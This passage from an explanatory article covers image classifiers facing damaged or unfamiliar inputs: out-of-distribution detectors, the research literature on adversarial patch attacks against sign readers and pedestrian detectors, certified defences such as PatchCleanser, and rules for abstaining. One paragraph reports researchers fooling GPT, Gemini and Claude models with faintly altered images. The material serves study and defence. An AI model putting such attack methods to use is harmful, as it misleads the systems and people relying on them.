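- Mahalanobis score: −min_c (*h* − *μ_c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ_c*). This is minus the squared distance to the nearest category average, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies.

In the last formula, the Σ in Σ⁻¹ is the covariance matrix, not a summation sign. The matrix is a table of how much the features vary, and vary together, within the categories. If the features vary independently, the squared distance is the sum of (*h_i* − *μ_i*)²/*σ_i*², where *σ_i*² is the variance of feature *i*. A difference of 2 then adds 16 to the squared distance if the feature's variance is 0.25, but only 1 if its variance is 4, so the detector largely discounts changes in features that normally vary a lot.

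The next table shows the three scores for the jug example, calculated with the last-layer form of the category scores given earlier and a variance of 1 for every feature.

| Input | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Squared distance to nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact jug | 0.665 | 4.41 | 0 |
| Intact mug | 0.576 | 3.55 | 0 |
| Intact bowl | 0.665 | 2.41 | 0 |
| Jug, every value halved | 0.333 | 1.10 | 1 |
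| Blank image | 0.665 | −1.59 | 2 |
| Jug, every value tripled | 0.993 | 20.01 | 16 |
| Jug with covered spout | 0.576 | 3.55 | 0 |

Softmax confidence detects damage that leaves several categories about equally likely, such as halving the values, but it misses the blank image. In a real network, it should detect blur or fog that pushes the outputs towards a tie, but not if the damage pushes them towards one very common category.

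The energy score flags both the halved jug and the blank image, because a weak signal lowers all the category scores. It therefore suits fading, darkness and heavy blur. But the tripled jug gets a far higher energy score than any intact object. Damage that strengthens the signal inside a network, as impulse noise did in the network that estimated people's ages, can therefore make an input look more familiar.

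Mahalanobis distance catches both weak and strong signals. But it needs good category averages and a good estimate of the normal variation, which is hard to get for large, irregular sets of feature vectors. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, it worked well on small image collections but was at first unstable on ImageNet, and rescaling the feature vectors later solved much of the problem.

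The four numbers don't distinguish the jug with the covered spout from an intact mug. A real feature vector has hundreds of numbers, so it may contain some trace of the box in front of the spout, depending on what the network learned to record.

The energy score's accuracy also depends on the type of network. When Guglielmo and Masana used it to tell ImageNet's categories from new ones, the AUROC was 0.84 with the convolutional network ResNet-50, 0.72 with a vision transformer and 0.59 with a large version of ConvNeXt. Their own method raised the AUROC for ConvNeXt to 0.85. Before computing the score, it sorts the values in the feature vector by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank in ordinary images. However, if fading halved every value, their order wouldn't change, so the corrected score would be the same as for the original image. Real fading doesn't shrink all features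 equally, but the method still discards information about signal strength that could help to detect it.

### What should a detector flag?

Computing an AUROC requires labeling each input as good or bad. Three definitions of "bad" are in use, and they differ most in how they classify damaged members of known categories.

Suppose a camera system receives 100 pictures of whole objects, 100 of half-hidden objects from known categories, and 100 of objects from new categories. The classifier correctly names 95 of the whole objects and 70 of the half-hidden ones, and is necessarily wrong about all the new ones. The table shows what a perfect detector would do under each definition.

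| Definition of a bad input | Pictures flagged | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shift from the training data | 200 | 70 | 5 |
| New categories only | 100 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong answers only | 135 | 0 | 0 |

Anthony and colleagues treat ink marks and other foreign objects in medical images as bad inputs, even when the model was trained to recognize the patient's diagnosis. In their tests, a skin-lesion classifier lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on images with purple ink and 9 on images with black ink. Hospitals don't record which images have ink on them, so the only way to find the marks is to check the images themselves. Nobody can list in advance every mark that will cause harm. In recent guidance, US and EU regulators highlight the need to handle unusual inputs.

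The case against flagging every shift is that a good model should cope with many of them. Li and colleagues point out that users usually want a model to label a noisy image, or one from another hospital, rather than just report that it is different. Engineers also design networks so that their outputs stay the same under such changes. A detector that checks those outputs for covariate shift is looking for changes the engineers tried to prevent.

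Full-spectrum tests also score a detector on whether it accepts altered images of familiar categories. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) counts three altered versions of ImageNet as good inputs: newly collected photographs, corrupted photographs, and drawings or other artistic renderings. It counts only new categories as bad. A detector loses points if it rates a snowy picture of a familiar dog as more suspect than a clear picture of an unfamiliar animal.

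Their own detector divides an image into several regions, names each one separately, and checks whether training images contained the same combination of names. In one example, an ocean scene with a dog and a shark, an ordinary network concentrated on the dog and so gave the image a confidence of 52.9%. Combining the regions lowered the confidence to 20.8%. On the full-spectrum test, the method's AUROC was about 0.035 higher than the best earlier method's. However, the method could give images of partly covered objects too low a confidence, because an unusual object in front of a familiar one also produces an unusual combination, even when the familiar one is easy to name.

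Full-spectrum tests also do not measure whether a detector can tell that an input is too damaged to trust. They count a corrupted picture of a known category as good whether or not the classifier can still name the category, so they would penalise a detector that correctly warned of an unreadable picture.

Corruption also makes new categories harder to detect. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same 15 corruptions, at full strength, to both known and new categories, as fog would affect everything in front of a car. Detectors that relied on statistics from the clean training images, including Mahalanobis distance, fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. The corruptions had moved every feature vector away from the training averages, so distance from those averages was no longer much help in telling new categories from known ones.

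Their remedy is to replace the training averages with two running averages, one for inputs that seem known and one for inputs that seem new, and to update both as images arrive. An input's score is *d*_new/(*d*_known + *d*_new), where *d*_known and *d*_new are its distances from the two averages. An input 2 units from the known average and 6 from the new one scores 0.75. On corrupted ImageNet images, this gave an AUROC at least 0.09 higher than the other methods. The main tests mixed known and new categories in equal numbers, a far larger share of new objects than most cameras would encounter. The method also treats fog as normal by design, so it doesn't warn when fog is too thick.

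A detector could instead respond only to shifts that affect the model's answers. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, measure this with

*S* = −E_q[∇*f*(*x*) · ∇log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*))].

Here *p* describes how common each input was in training, *q* describes how common it is now, and ∇*f* describes how the model's output changes with each part of the input. E_q is the average over the new inputs. The product is large only if the data have moved in a direction that the model is sensitive to.

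Suppose a model's output is *x*_1 − *x*_2, and that both inputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training. If both means rise by 1, the average output stays the same and *S* is 0. If the first rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, the average output rises by 2 and *S* is −2. A detector based only on how unusual the inputs are would treat the two changes as equally serious. In a similar experiment by Kozyra and Reinert, the model's errors varied strongly with the direction of the shift, while a density-based score stayed nearly constant. In practice, calculating *S* requires a second model to estimate how common inputs were in training, and errors in that estimate can distort *S*.

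Failure detection counts an input as bad if the model's answer is wrong, whatever the cause. This includes wrong answers about ordinary images, which OOD detection leaves out. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared a large set of scores on both tasks. Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at catching misnamed images of known categories, in both convolutional networks and transformers. For new categories, the best scores depended on the type of network and on how different the new images were. A detector that is best at finding new categories may therefore be a poor choice for finding damaged images that a model will misname.

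No detector could perfectly achieve the table's goal of catching wrong answers. When a box hides the side where a mug would have its handle, even the ideal observer is right half the time by luck. Nothing in the images separates the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, so a sensible detector would give them all the same poor score and be counted as failing on the half that happened to be right. This goal also ties the detector to one model, because retraining the classifier changes which answers are wrong.

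### The wrong-question argument

Li and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detectors measure the wrong thing. A detector should estimate how likely an input is to come from a different distribution than the training data. Scores based on a classifier's outputs measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give, and scores based on feature vectors measure how far an input's features are from those in training. Both quantities are often higher for out-of-distribution inputs, but the researchers argue that no adjustment can make them measure the likelihood that an input is out-of-distribution, because training on known categories gives a network no reason to learn what distinguishes those categories from everything else.

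For example, one network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those categories but could hardly distinguish dogs from them (an AUROC of 0.537).

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features. They took the feature vectors of four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ImageNet's images from images of other things. Unlike a real detector, the oracle was trained on labelled examples of both, but it still could not separate them cleanly on the harder collections. They call the remaining shortfall in AUROC irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. That is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier could find differences that a linear one misses. But even with features from the largest network they tested, a transformer pretrained on images from the internet, the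 shortfall was more than 5% on the hardest collection.

Real detectors could in principle have avoided part of their shortfall. When the researchers restricted Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that were best for detecting one collection of new images, its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But choosing these directions required examples of the new images, and directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others.

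Output-based scores failed on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable and the classifier's confidence is low. When the familiar images were photographs like these, the AUROC for separating them from new categories was only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of ImageNet's categories, received confidences as high as ordinary photographs. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones also passed across 14 networks.

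Showing a network unfamiliar images during training has its own drawbacks. In one method, outlier exposure, the network is trained to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outside images. This helped it detect most new categories, but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on known categories with covariate shift. Li and colleagues also trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class because they resemble cups. It did not do the same for hamsters and mice.

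The argument also applies to models that learn how common each image is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input *x* is an outsider depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | outsider)/*p*(*x*), so knowing *p*(*x*) alone is not enough to determine it. When Li and colleagues deliberately made such a model of ImageNet's feature vectors less accurate, it became better at detecting outsiders.

### Damaged members of known categories

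Most of this evidence concerns new categories, and the argument applies only partly to familiar objects that are covered or broken. A classifier will mislabel a dog whose feature vector looks like a cat's. But if a half-hidden car's feature vector looks like a whole car's, the classifier still gives the right answer, even though the detector misses the hedge in front of the car. Overlapping features cause misclassification only when a damaged object resembles the wrong category, as the jug with the covered spout resembles the mug.

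Label uncertainty is also more reasonable to measure for partly hidden objects than for objects from unknown categories. If a vessel's spout is hidden, the classifier has to decide whether it is a jug or a mug, but it makes no sense to ask whether an airplane is more likely to be a cat or a dog. A failure detector should flag a picture that fits two known categories, while a novelty detector should not. This fits Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's result that softmax-based scores are best at catching misclassified images of known categories, although their tests did not focus on covered objects.

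This defence of softmax confidence assumes that a classifier's confidence falls when the evidence is weak. Jain and colleagues' crossword puzzles show how this can fail, since a network that mistakes black squares for a familiar pattern may assign high confidence to its answer. Training on covered images should help, because the network then learns how ambiguous such pictures are.

The same training can weaken detectors that rely on features. Ideally, a network trained to recognize partly hidden cars produces nearly the same feature vector for a car with or without a hedge in front of it, which leaves little difference for Mahalanobis distance to measure. This is harmless when the car is lightly covered, but it becomes a problem when so little is visible that the network's answer is effectively a guess. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a related tradeoff, in which networks with stronger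 neural collapse were better at detecting outsiders but worse at handling new kinds of images.

Training examples of covering and dirt are easier to collect than examples of new kinds of object. Li and colleagues accept that an "anything else" category can work if its training examples resemble what the system will encounter, but say that this is often unrealistic. There are endless kinds of new object, but a camera's lens gets dirty in a limited number of ways, and engineers can photograph most of them. A separate detector trained on these pictures judges directly whether an input is too damaged to trust, without relying on a classifier trained for something else. Occlusion maps and the monitors that check a car's cameras work this way. This approach still doesn't cover rare obstructions or damage to the object itself, which can take endless forms.

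### Red ink and black ink

Anthony and colleagues found that an intruding object that stands out more from the training images is often no easier to detect, contrary to what most researchers assume. With their skin-lesion classifier, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink marks than for black ones, although black ink stands out more against the reddish lesions.

They call this the Invisible Gorilla effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the game. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are watching for.

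The team tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks, which included skin photographs, chest X-rays, metal nuts and pills. They labelled the colour of the marks in 11,355 images. Most methods did worse when the marks differed in colour from the object of interest. On the real skin images, the average drop in AUROC was 0.071 for methods based on feature vectors and 0.015 for methods based on the model's outputs. Many of the output-based methods also scored lower to begin with, so their advantage is smaller than it sounds.

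Red and black marks might differ in other ways, such as size or position. To rule this out, the researchers recoloured the colour charts beside the lesions, turning reddish ones black and the others the colour of a lesion, while keeping their texture. The drop remained for most methods. The X-ray experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the object of interest instead of the mark. A classifier had learned to spot enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and its detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones, with AUROC falling by 0.063 from the brightest to the darkest. When the team darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new models, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones, by 0.043. The squares were the same in both experiments, so the reversal must come from what the classifier had learned to look for.

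A likely mechanism is the variance adjustment in the Mahalanobis formula. If colour varies a lot among the training images, the detector gives less weight to differences in colour, so a mark with a very different colour adds little to the distance. The directions in feature space that best separated reddish marks from others also tended to have high variance (rank correlation 0.47). This is moderate support for the explanation, but the variance adjustment can't explain the smaller drops in methods that don't use it.

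The team tried two remedies. Randomly changing the colours of the training images narrowed the gap for some methods but widened it for others, and strong changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. The second remedy worked better. The team found the five directions most sensitive to the marks' colour and removed them from the feature vectors before computing the score, which narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods. They found the directions with colour charts and tested them on ink, so the remedy carried over from one kind of mark to another. Li and colleagues' directions did not carry over between collections, but those collections differed from each other much more than colour charts differ from ink on the same kind of skin photograph. The remedy also requires sample marks in several colours, which an engineer may not have.

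One method had no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks. It uses a separate diffusion model to reconstruct each image and compares the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel, so it doesn't depend on the features the classifier learned. But some other methods that ran separately from the classifier had large drops, so this independence doesn't guarantee success.

A large obstruction may be fairly easy to notice, at least in images as uniform as close-ups of skin. The squares filled 1% of the image, and the researchers left out colour charts that filled 10% or more because the detectors found those easily whatever their colour. The danger is a small obstruction over a decisive part, such as a leaf over a jug's spout. The ease of detecting a mark is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Across ink colours, the correlation between the AUROC and the loss of accuracy was only 0.39.

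### Checking the parts

A detector that reduces a whole image to one score can easily overlook a small difference. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore check an object part by part. Their system uses CLIP and needs no further training. A language model first lists the visible parts of each known category, such as a bird's head, wings and legs. The system finds each part in the image, blurs everything else, and checks whether CLIP recognises the part. It combines the results as

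max_y *P*(*y*) × (average of *P*(part) over the parts of category *y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the probability of the category given the whole image.

Suppose an intact jug gets a category probability of 0.8 and each of its four parts gets 0.9. The score is the category probability times the average part probability, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If a box hides the spout and lowers that part's probability to 0.1, the average falls to 0.7 and the score to 0.56, even if the category probability stays at 0.8.

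Another score measures how well the parts are arranged. The system matches small patches of the parts with patches in a few reference images of the category, then looks for a shift, rotation or stretch that would line them all up. If none fits, the score is low. A cup with its handle on the inside would score low, even though each of its parts looks normal.

The gains are large where categories differ in detail. With some bird species as known categories and others as new ones, a standard CLIP-based detector had an AUROC of 0.754 and accepted 73% of the new birds when its threshold was set so that it accepted 95% of the known ones. The component method had an AUROC of 0.952 and accepted 23% of the new birds. In a separate test with the dataset's own part labels, checking a single part raised the AUROC from 0.754 to 0.958. On computer-generated objects with parts in impossible places, the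 method scored 0.942, compared with 0.763 for the best earlier method.

These results answer part of Li and colleagues' objection. The features of a broadly trained model can contain much more information about outsiders than whole-image scores extract, and a list of parts helps to find it without examples of outsiders. The results don't show that the remaining overlap is harmless, and they provide no evidence about the Invisible Gorilla effect, because the tests used birds and everyday objects instead of marks on medical images. Blurring everything outside a part might even hide such a mark from the detector.

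The method is also slow. It processes 1.5 images per second on a fast graphics card, compared with 89 for the standard detector. A simplified version that uses the same list of parts but doesn't locate them runs at 85 images per second and had an AUROC of 0.921 on the birds.

Some of the tests follow the full-spectrum approach and count cluttered, oddly angled and partly hidden household objects as good inputs. The method remained competitive on these tests, while most others became clearly worse. But a missing part lowers the score by design. In one of Liu, Chang and colleagues' examples, the system correctly rejects a crane barge because it lacks parts of a drilling platform. A real drilling platform would lose points in the same way if a ship hid those parts or a storm tore them off.

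An occlusion map could separate two of these cases. If it showed a ship covering the place where the missing parts should be, the system could leave those parts out of the average, as it can with the jug's hidden spout. If nothing covered that place, the parts would be absent, and the system would still have to work out whether the object was a damaged platform or a different kind of vessel.

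## Can someone cause the failure on purpose?

Yes, researchers have made recognition systems misread road signs and miss a pedestrian by adding a small printed pattern that leaves most of the object in view. Results against commercial sign readers are mixed, because an attack that works on one system often fails on another. Some defences guarantee the right answer for certain images against any patch up to a chosen size, but only if the model can still recognize the object when parts of the image are hidden.

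### Covers and patches

A branch may cover part of a speed-limit sign by chance, but someone can also tape over the digits on purpose so that neither drivers nor cameras can read them. Both mainly hide information, whereas an adversarial patch adds misleading information. The attacker uses a computer to search for a pattern that pushes a model towards a wrong answer, often one chosen in advance. A person still recognizes the object and sees the patch as an odd sticker.

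A road test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) separates the effect of a patch's pattern from the effect of covering part of the body. Researchers filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them when the sheet carried an optimised patch. The paper hid about as much of the body both times, so the covering alone can't explain the failure. This was a single simple test, and the researchers could not control all the conditions.

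*Off the Rails* (2026) makes a similar comparison for driving planners, programs that choose a car's path. On one recorded drive, an optimised patch succeeded against all four planners, while a patch of random texture left their collision rates unchanged. The measure of success was loose, since the random patch also had a 100% success rate against one planner. Across all recorded drives, the optimised patch lowered another planner's score by at most 3.3%.

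A plain cover in the right place can cause more errors than an optimised patch in a random one. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, trained a small network to name 43 kinds of German traffic sign. It misread 2.1% of clean images, and 23.9% when an optimised patch covered 2.4% of the image at a random position. A plain black square caused about 3% errors near the edge of the image and 50–59% over the centre, where it hid the digits that distinguish signs for 30, 50 and 80. The square was about three times as large as the patch, so these results don't show which is worse at equal size.

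### Tests on signs and current systems

Tom Brown and colleagues introduced printable patches in 2017. In their best-known demonstration, a printed sticker placed beside a banana made a classifier label the banana as a toaster. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. That classifier was a research model whose inner workings the team knew.

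A 2025 study ran the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial traffic-sign readers. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than academic results had suggested, though some worked every time against particular functions of particular systems. One likely reason for the lower success rate is that many commercial systems store a sign's location once they detect it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign then has to make the system miss it in every frame, because one correct reading is enough for the system to store it.

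Attacks also work on large vision-language models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 models, used through their ordinary web pages, described altered pictures as the researchers intended. They mistook a panda for a dog, a pizza for elephants and a dog for a set of tools. The alterations seem to be faint noise over the whole picture, so an attacker would have to change the image file instead of putting a sticker on the object. Because the examples were selected, they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

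A system can also identify an obstacle correctly but react to it wrongly. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes could make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is.

### Masking every place a patch could be

Many defences stop the attacks their designers tested but fail once attackers adapt. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack of a given kind, even by someone who knows everything about the model and the defence. The main certified defence against patch attacks is PatchCleanser, which works with any image classifier. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes a single square patch of limited size that can contain any pixels and sit anywhere in the image.

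Engineers first choose a set of masks, which are plain squares that blank out part of the image. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask must hide all of it. Suppose the image is a strip of ten cells and the patch is two cells wide. Three masks, each four cells wide, are enough:

| Mask | Cells hidden | Patch positions completely hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 |
| B | 4–7 | 4–5, 5–6, 6–7 |
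| C | 7–10 | 7–8, 8–9, 9–10 |

The masks overlap slightly so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If the masks start *s* cells apart and the patch is *p* cells wide, each mask must be at least *p* + *s* − 1 cells wide, here 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. In a real image the same rule applies to both height and width, and PatchCleanser normally uses 36 masks in a 6-by-6 grid.

The system then works in three steps:

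1. It applies each mask separately and has the classifier name every masked version. If all the names agree, that name is the final answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each version whose name differs from the most common one and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the name stays the same throughout, that name is the final answer.
3. If no name passes step 2, the most common name from step 1 is the final answer.

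### Why the answer must be right

Suppose the strip shows a jug, and the classifier names the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs where both masks are in the same place. An attacker then puts a patch on cells 5–6. In the next table, "open" marks the answers that the attacker may be able to control.

| First mask | A as second mask | B as second mask | C as second mask |
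|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | jug | open |
| B | jug | jug | jug |
| C | open | jug | open |

Applying a mask twice changes nothing, so the diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the single-mask answers. Mask B hides the whole patch. Any version that includes B is therefore identical to the clean picture under the same masks, and the classifier answers "jug". This rules out a wrong final answer at every step:

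- In step 1, mask B alone gives "jug", so the names can agree only on "jug".
- In step 2, a wrong name from A or C would have to survive the addition of B, but B turns the answer into "jug".
- In step 3, a wrong name could be the most common only if "jug" were in the minority. Step 2 would then have tested mask B, found "jug" throughout its row and returned it.

The argument holds for any number of masks and any position of the patch, because some mask always does what B does here. To certify an image, engineers only need to test the clean version under every pair of masks. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that pass, and no patch within the limits can push accuracy on those images below it. The test requires the correct label, so it estimates how safe the system will be in use but doesn't guarantee the system's answer to any new picture.

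### Accuracy and computing cost

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same model without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a patch that fills 2% of the image. The best earlier defence reached 54.6% on clean images and 26.0% certified accuracy. On only ten ImageNet categories, PatchCleanser reached 99.6% on clean images and 96.4% certified accuracy.

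The extra protection takes time. With 36 masks, the system needed an average of 0.67 seconds per image, long enough for a camera running at 30 frames per second to record 20 frames. Using fewer masks, which then have to be larger, cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *PatchCURE* that many strong defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an unprotected model. Their method applies the masks to a middle layer of the network instead of the image, so only the layers after it run more than once. Each feature from the earlier layers depends on a small region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only some of them. The fastest version is about as fast as an unprotected model, and its certified accuracy is more than 18 points higher than that of earlier fast defences, though lower than PatchCleanser's.

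### Recognition under the masks

PatchCleanser's guarantee depends on how well the model recognizes partly covered objects. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations to test (630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks), and the image can't be certified if the model gets any of them wrong.

With ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% of traffic-sign test images for their small network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. For the small network, they could certify none of the 651 speed-limit signs. With the defence in place, the two networks still named 93.8% and 96.1% of clean signs correctly, so accuracy on clean signs did not reveal the problem. Under an actual patch attack, the defence slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, from 76.6% to 74.6%.

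The team then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, and ResNet-50 with the defence scored 85.7% under attack. The attack had targeted the network without its defence, so one that targeted the defended network could lower accuracy further, but not below the certified 60.0% on these images.

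Training can't help when a pair of masks hides everything that distinguishes two categories, such as the digits on speed-limit signs. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, also found ImageNet pictures in which the masks hide the object completely. For other pictures, they trained on the most harmful masks, which they found by searching for the worst single mask and then the worst second mask to add to it. With a set of 36 masks, this search takes 71 tests instead of the 666 needed to try every combination. The training raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% against a patch filling 3% of the image.

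*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 75.5% for a 2% patch, with only one round of masks. But this is not the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's, because the paper's theorems concern where to put the masks, and its voting rule can fail. When the answers disagree, the rule picks a name that appears exactly *k* times, where *k* is the number of masks that hide each possible patch. On the ten-cell strip, *k* is 1. If a patch on cells 5–6 fools the classifier only under mask A, the three answers are "mug", "jug" and "jug". "Mug" appears exactly once, so the rule returns the wrong name. PatchCleanser would add mask B to the version named "mug", get "jug", and reject "mug".

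One round of masks can give the weaker guarantee that the system will detect the patch. Xiang and colleagues tested an older defence of this type, Minority Reports, and certified detection for up to 74.3% of images. But an attacker can make such a system withhold its answer every time.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

PatchCleanser's proof depends on the size, shape and number of patches that the engineers planned for. If they underestimate the size, the guarantee no longer holds. If they allow for stronger attacks, they can certify fewer images, as this table for 500 ImageNet pictures shows.

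| Attack allowed for | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 68.2 |
| One square, 2% of the image | 63.2 |
| One rectangle of any shape, 1% of the image | 49.8 |
| Two squares, 1% of the image each | 45.8 |

In a separate test of larger single squares, certified accuracy was 46.1% for a patch filling 8% of the image and 20.5% for one filling a quarter of it. Several large patches are harder to defend against. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MRCert* that two recent defences, including PatchCURE, could not certify any image against two patches that each fill about 5% of it.

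Another gap concerns pictures that already contain a patch. A system in use doesn't know the correct label, so it would have to check whether its answers for the masked copies match its answer for the unmasked picture. A successful patch changes the answer for the unmasked picture, so the check fails even when the defence recovers the correct label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues address this by using up to four masks at once. With patches filling 0.5% of the image, their method certified the correct answer for 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet pictures, while PatchCURE certified none. But its certified accuracy on clean images was lower, at 57.8% against 63.5%.

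Masks offer little protection when someone changes the whole object. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes an attempt to confuse Flock's commercial cameras. A mask large enough to hide that pattern would also hide the car. Faint noise over a whole picture causes the same problem, since every masked version still contains most of the noise.

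## What should a system do when it cannot see well enough?

When a system can't identify an object reliably, it can decline to answer, give a broader name, collect more evidence or pass the decision to a person instead of guessing. The best choice depends on how likely the system is to be wrong and how bad each outcome would be. Leaving a picture unlabelled in a photo library does little harm. Waiting for a better picture is riskier on a motorway, because the car keeps moving and its driver needs about four seconds' warning to stop for a stationary obstacle. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla drivers got enough warning when glare, fog or dust impaired their cars' cameras.

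### When declining is cheaper than guessing

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and abstention (declining to name a category) carries a penalty of *d*. If the system's preferred name is right with probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*. The system should answer when this is no greater than *d*, that is, when *p* ≥ 1 − *d*, and otherwise abstain. If *d* is 0.2, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 0.8.

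The threshold for answering depends only on the ratio of the penalty for abstaining to the penalty for an error. If a factory pays €1 for a person to inspect a doubtful part and loses €5 whenever the machine misjudges one, the machine should judge a part itself only when its probability of being right is at least 0.8. If the penalty for abstaining is high enough, the system should never abstain. With three categories, for example, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/3, so the average penalty for answering is at most 2/3 of the penalty for an error, and abstaining is never worthwhile if its penalty is higher than that.

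Chow's rule works only if the system's confidence matches its real chance of being right. Suppose a classifier gives a partly hidden object a softmax confidence of 0.85, but is right about such objects only 60% of the time. Under the rule, it answers because its expected loss appears to be 0.15, less than the 0.2 loss for abstaining. Its actual average loss on these objects is 0.4, twice the loss for abstaining.

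Checking overall accuracy can miss this error. Suppose the classifier gives every picture a confidence of 0.85. Nine in ten pictures show whole objects, and it is right about 85% of those. The rest show partly hidden objects, and it is right about 60% of those. Its overall accuracy is 82.5%, close to the stated 85% and still above the threshold. Answering every time gives an average loss of 0.175 per picture. Abstaining on the partly hidden objects would reduce that to 0.155, but the classifier can't use its confidence to identify them because it is the same for every picture.

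A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 85% of the time when its confidence is 0.85, and likewise for every other value. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all the category scores by one number before softmax. The scores of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox in the first section gave "cat" a share of 0.84. Dividing them by 2 lowers that share to 0.63, so with a threshold of 0.8 the classifier now abstains. Engineers choose the divisor using labelled pictures kept out of training. If those pictures are all clear, the divisor is tuned only for clear pictures. In a large comparison from 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration got worse as image corruption increased, and that good calibration on clean images didn't reliably carry over to corrupted ones.

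Chow's simple rule also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a shape on the road is a plastic bag with probability 0.99 and a child with probability 0.01. If braking for a bag has a loss of 1 and hitting a child has a loss of 10,000, then driving on has an expected loss of 100 and braking has an expected loss of about 1. The car should therefore brake, even though a classifier can be very confident that the shape is a bag. In general, a system should choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the action that suits the most likely category.

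### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Engineers often don't know in advance how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with no answer, so they look at how the error rate changes as a system answers less often. A risk-coverage curve plots the share of answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of inputs the system answers (coverage).

To draw the curve, engineers rank a classifier's answers on test pictures by confidence and remove the least confident ones step by step. In this made-up example, classifiers A and B each misname three of ten pictures. A's errors are its 7th, 9th and 10th most confident answers, and B's are its 2nd, 5th and 9th.

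| Pictures answered | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Most confident 8 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Most confident 6 | 0% | 33% |
| Most confident 4 | 0% | 25% |

Abstaining when confidence is low makes a system much safer if its errors are mostly among its least confident answers. Abstaining hardly helps if the errors are among its most confident answers, as with a network that confidently mistakes black squares for crossword puzzles.

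The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving them all would not change the curve, but it would make Chow's rule unreliable, because the rule uses their actual values. A system can therefore rank its answers well and still have a badly placed threshold. A bad threshold is easier to fix than a poor ranking, since engineers can move it once they have labelled pictures from the place where the system will operate.

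Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to choose a threshold that guarantees, with high probability, a maximum error rate on the images a network answers. On ImageNet, their network answered for almost 60% of the images, with a guarantee that the right name would be missing from its top five guesses for at most 2% of those answered. The guarantee applies only if later images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

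When a camera gets dirty, a fixed confidence threshold can fail in two ways. If confidence falls along with accuracy, the system answers less often. Operators can notice this without knowing the correct labels, and a drop in the answer rate from 90% to 40% is a good reason to clean the lens. If confidence stays high, errors increase while the answer rate hardly changes, so a steady answer rate is weak evidence that the system is still accurate.

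### Giving several names

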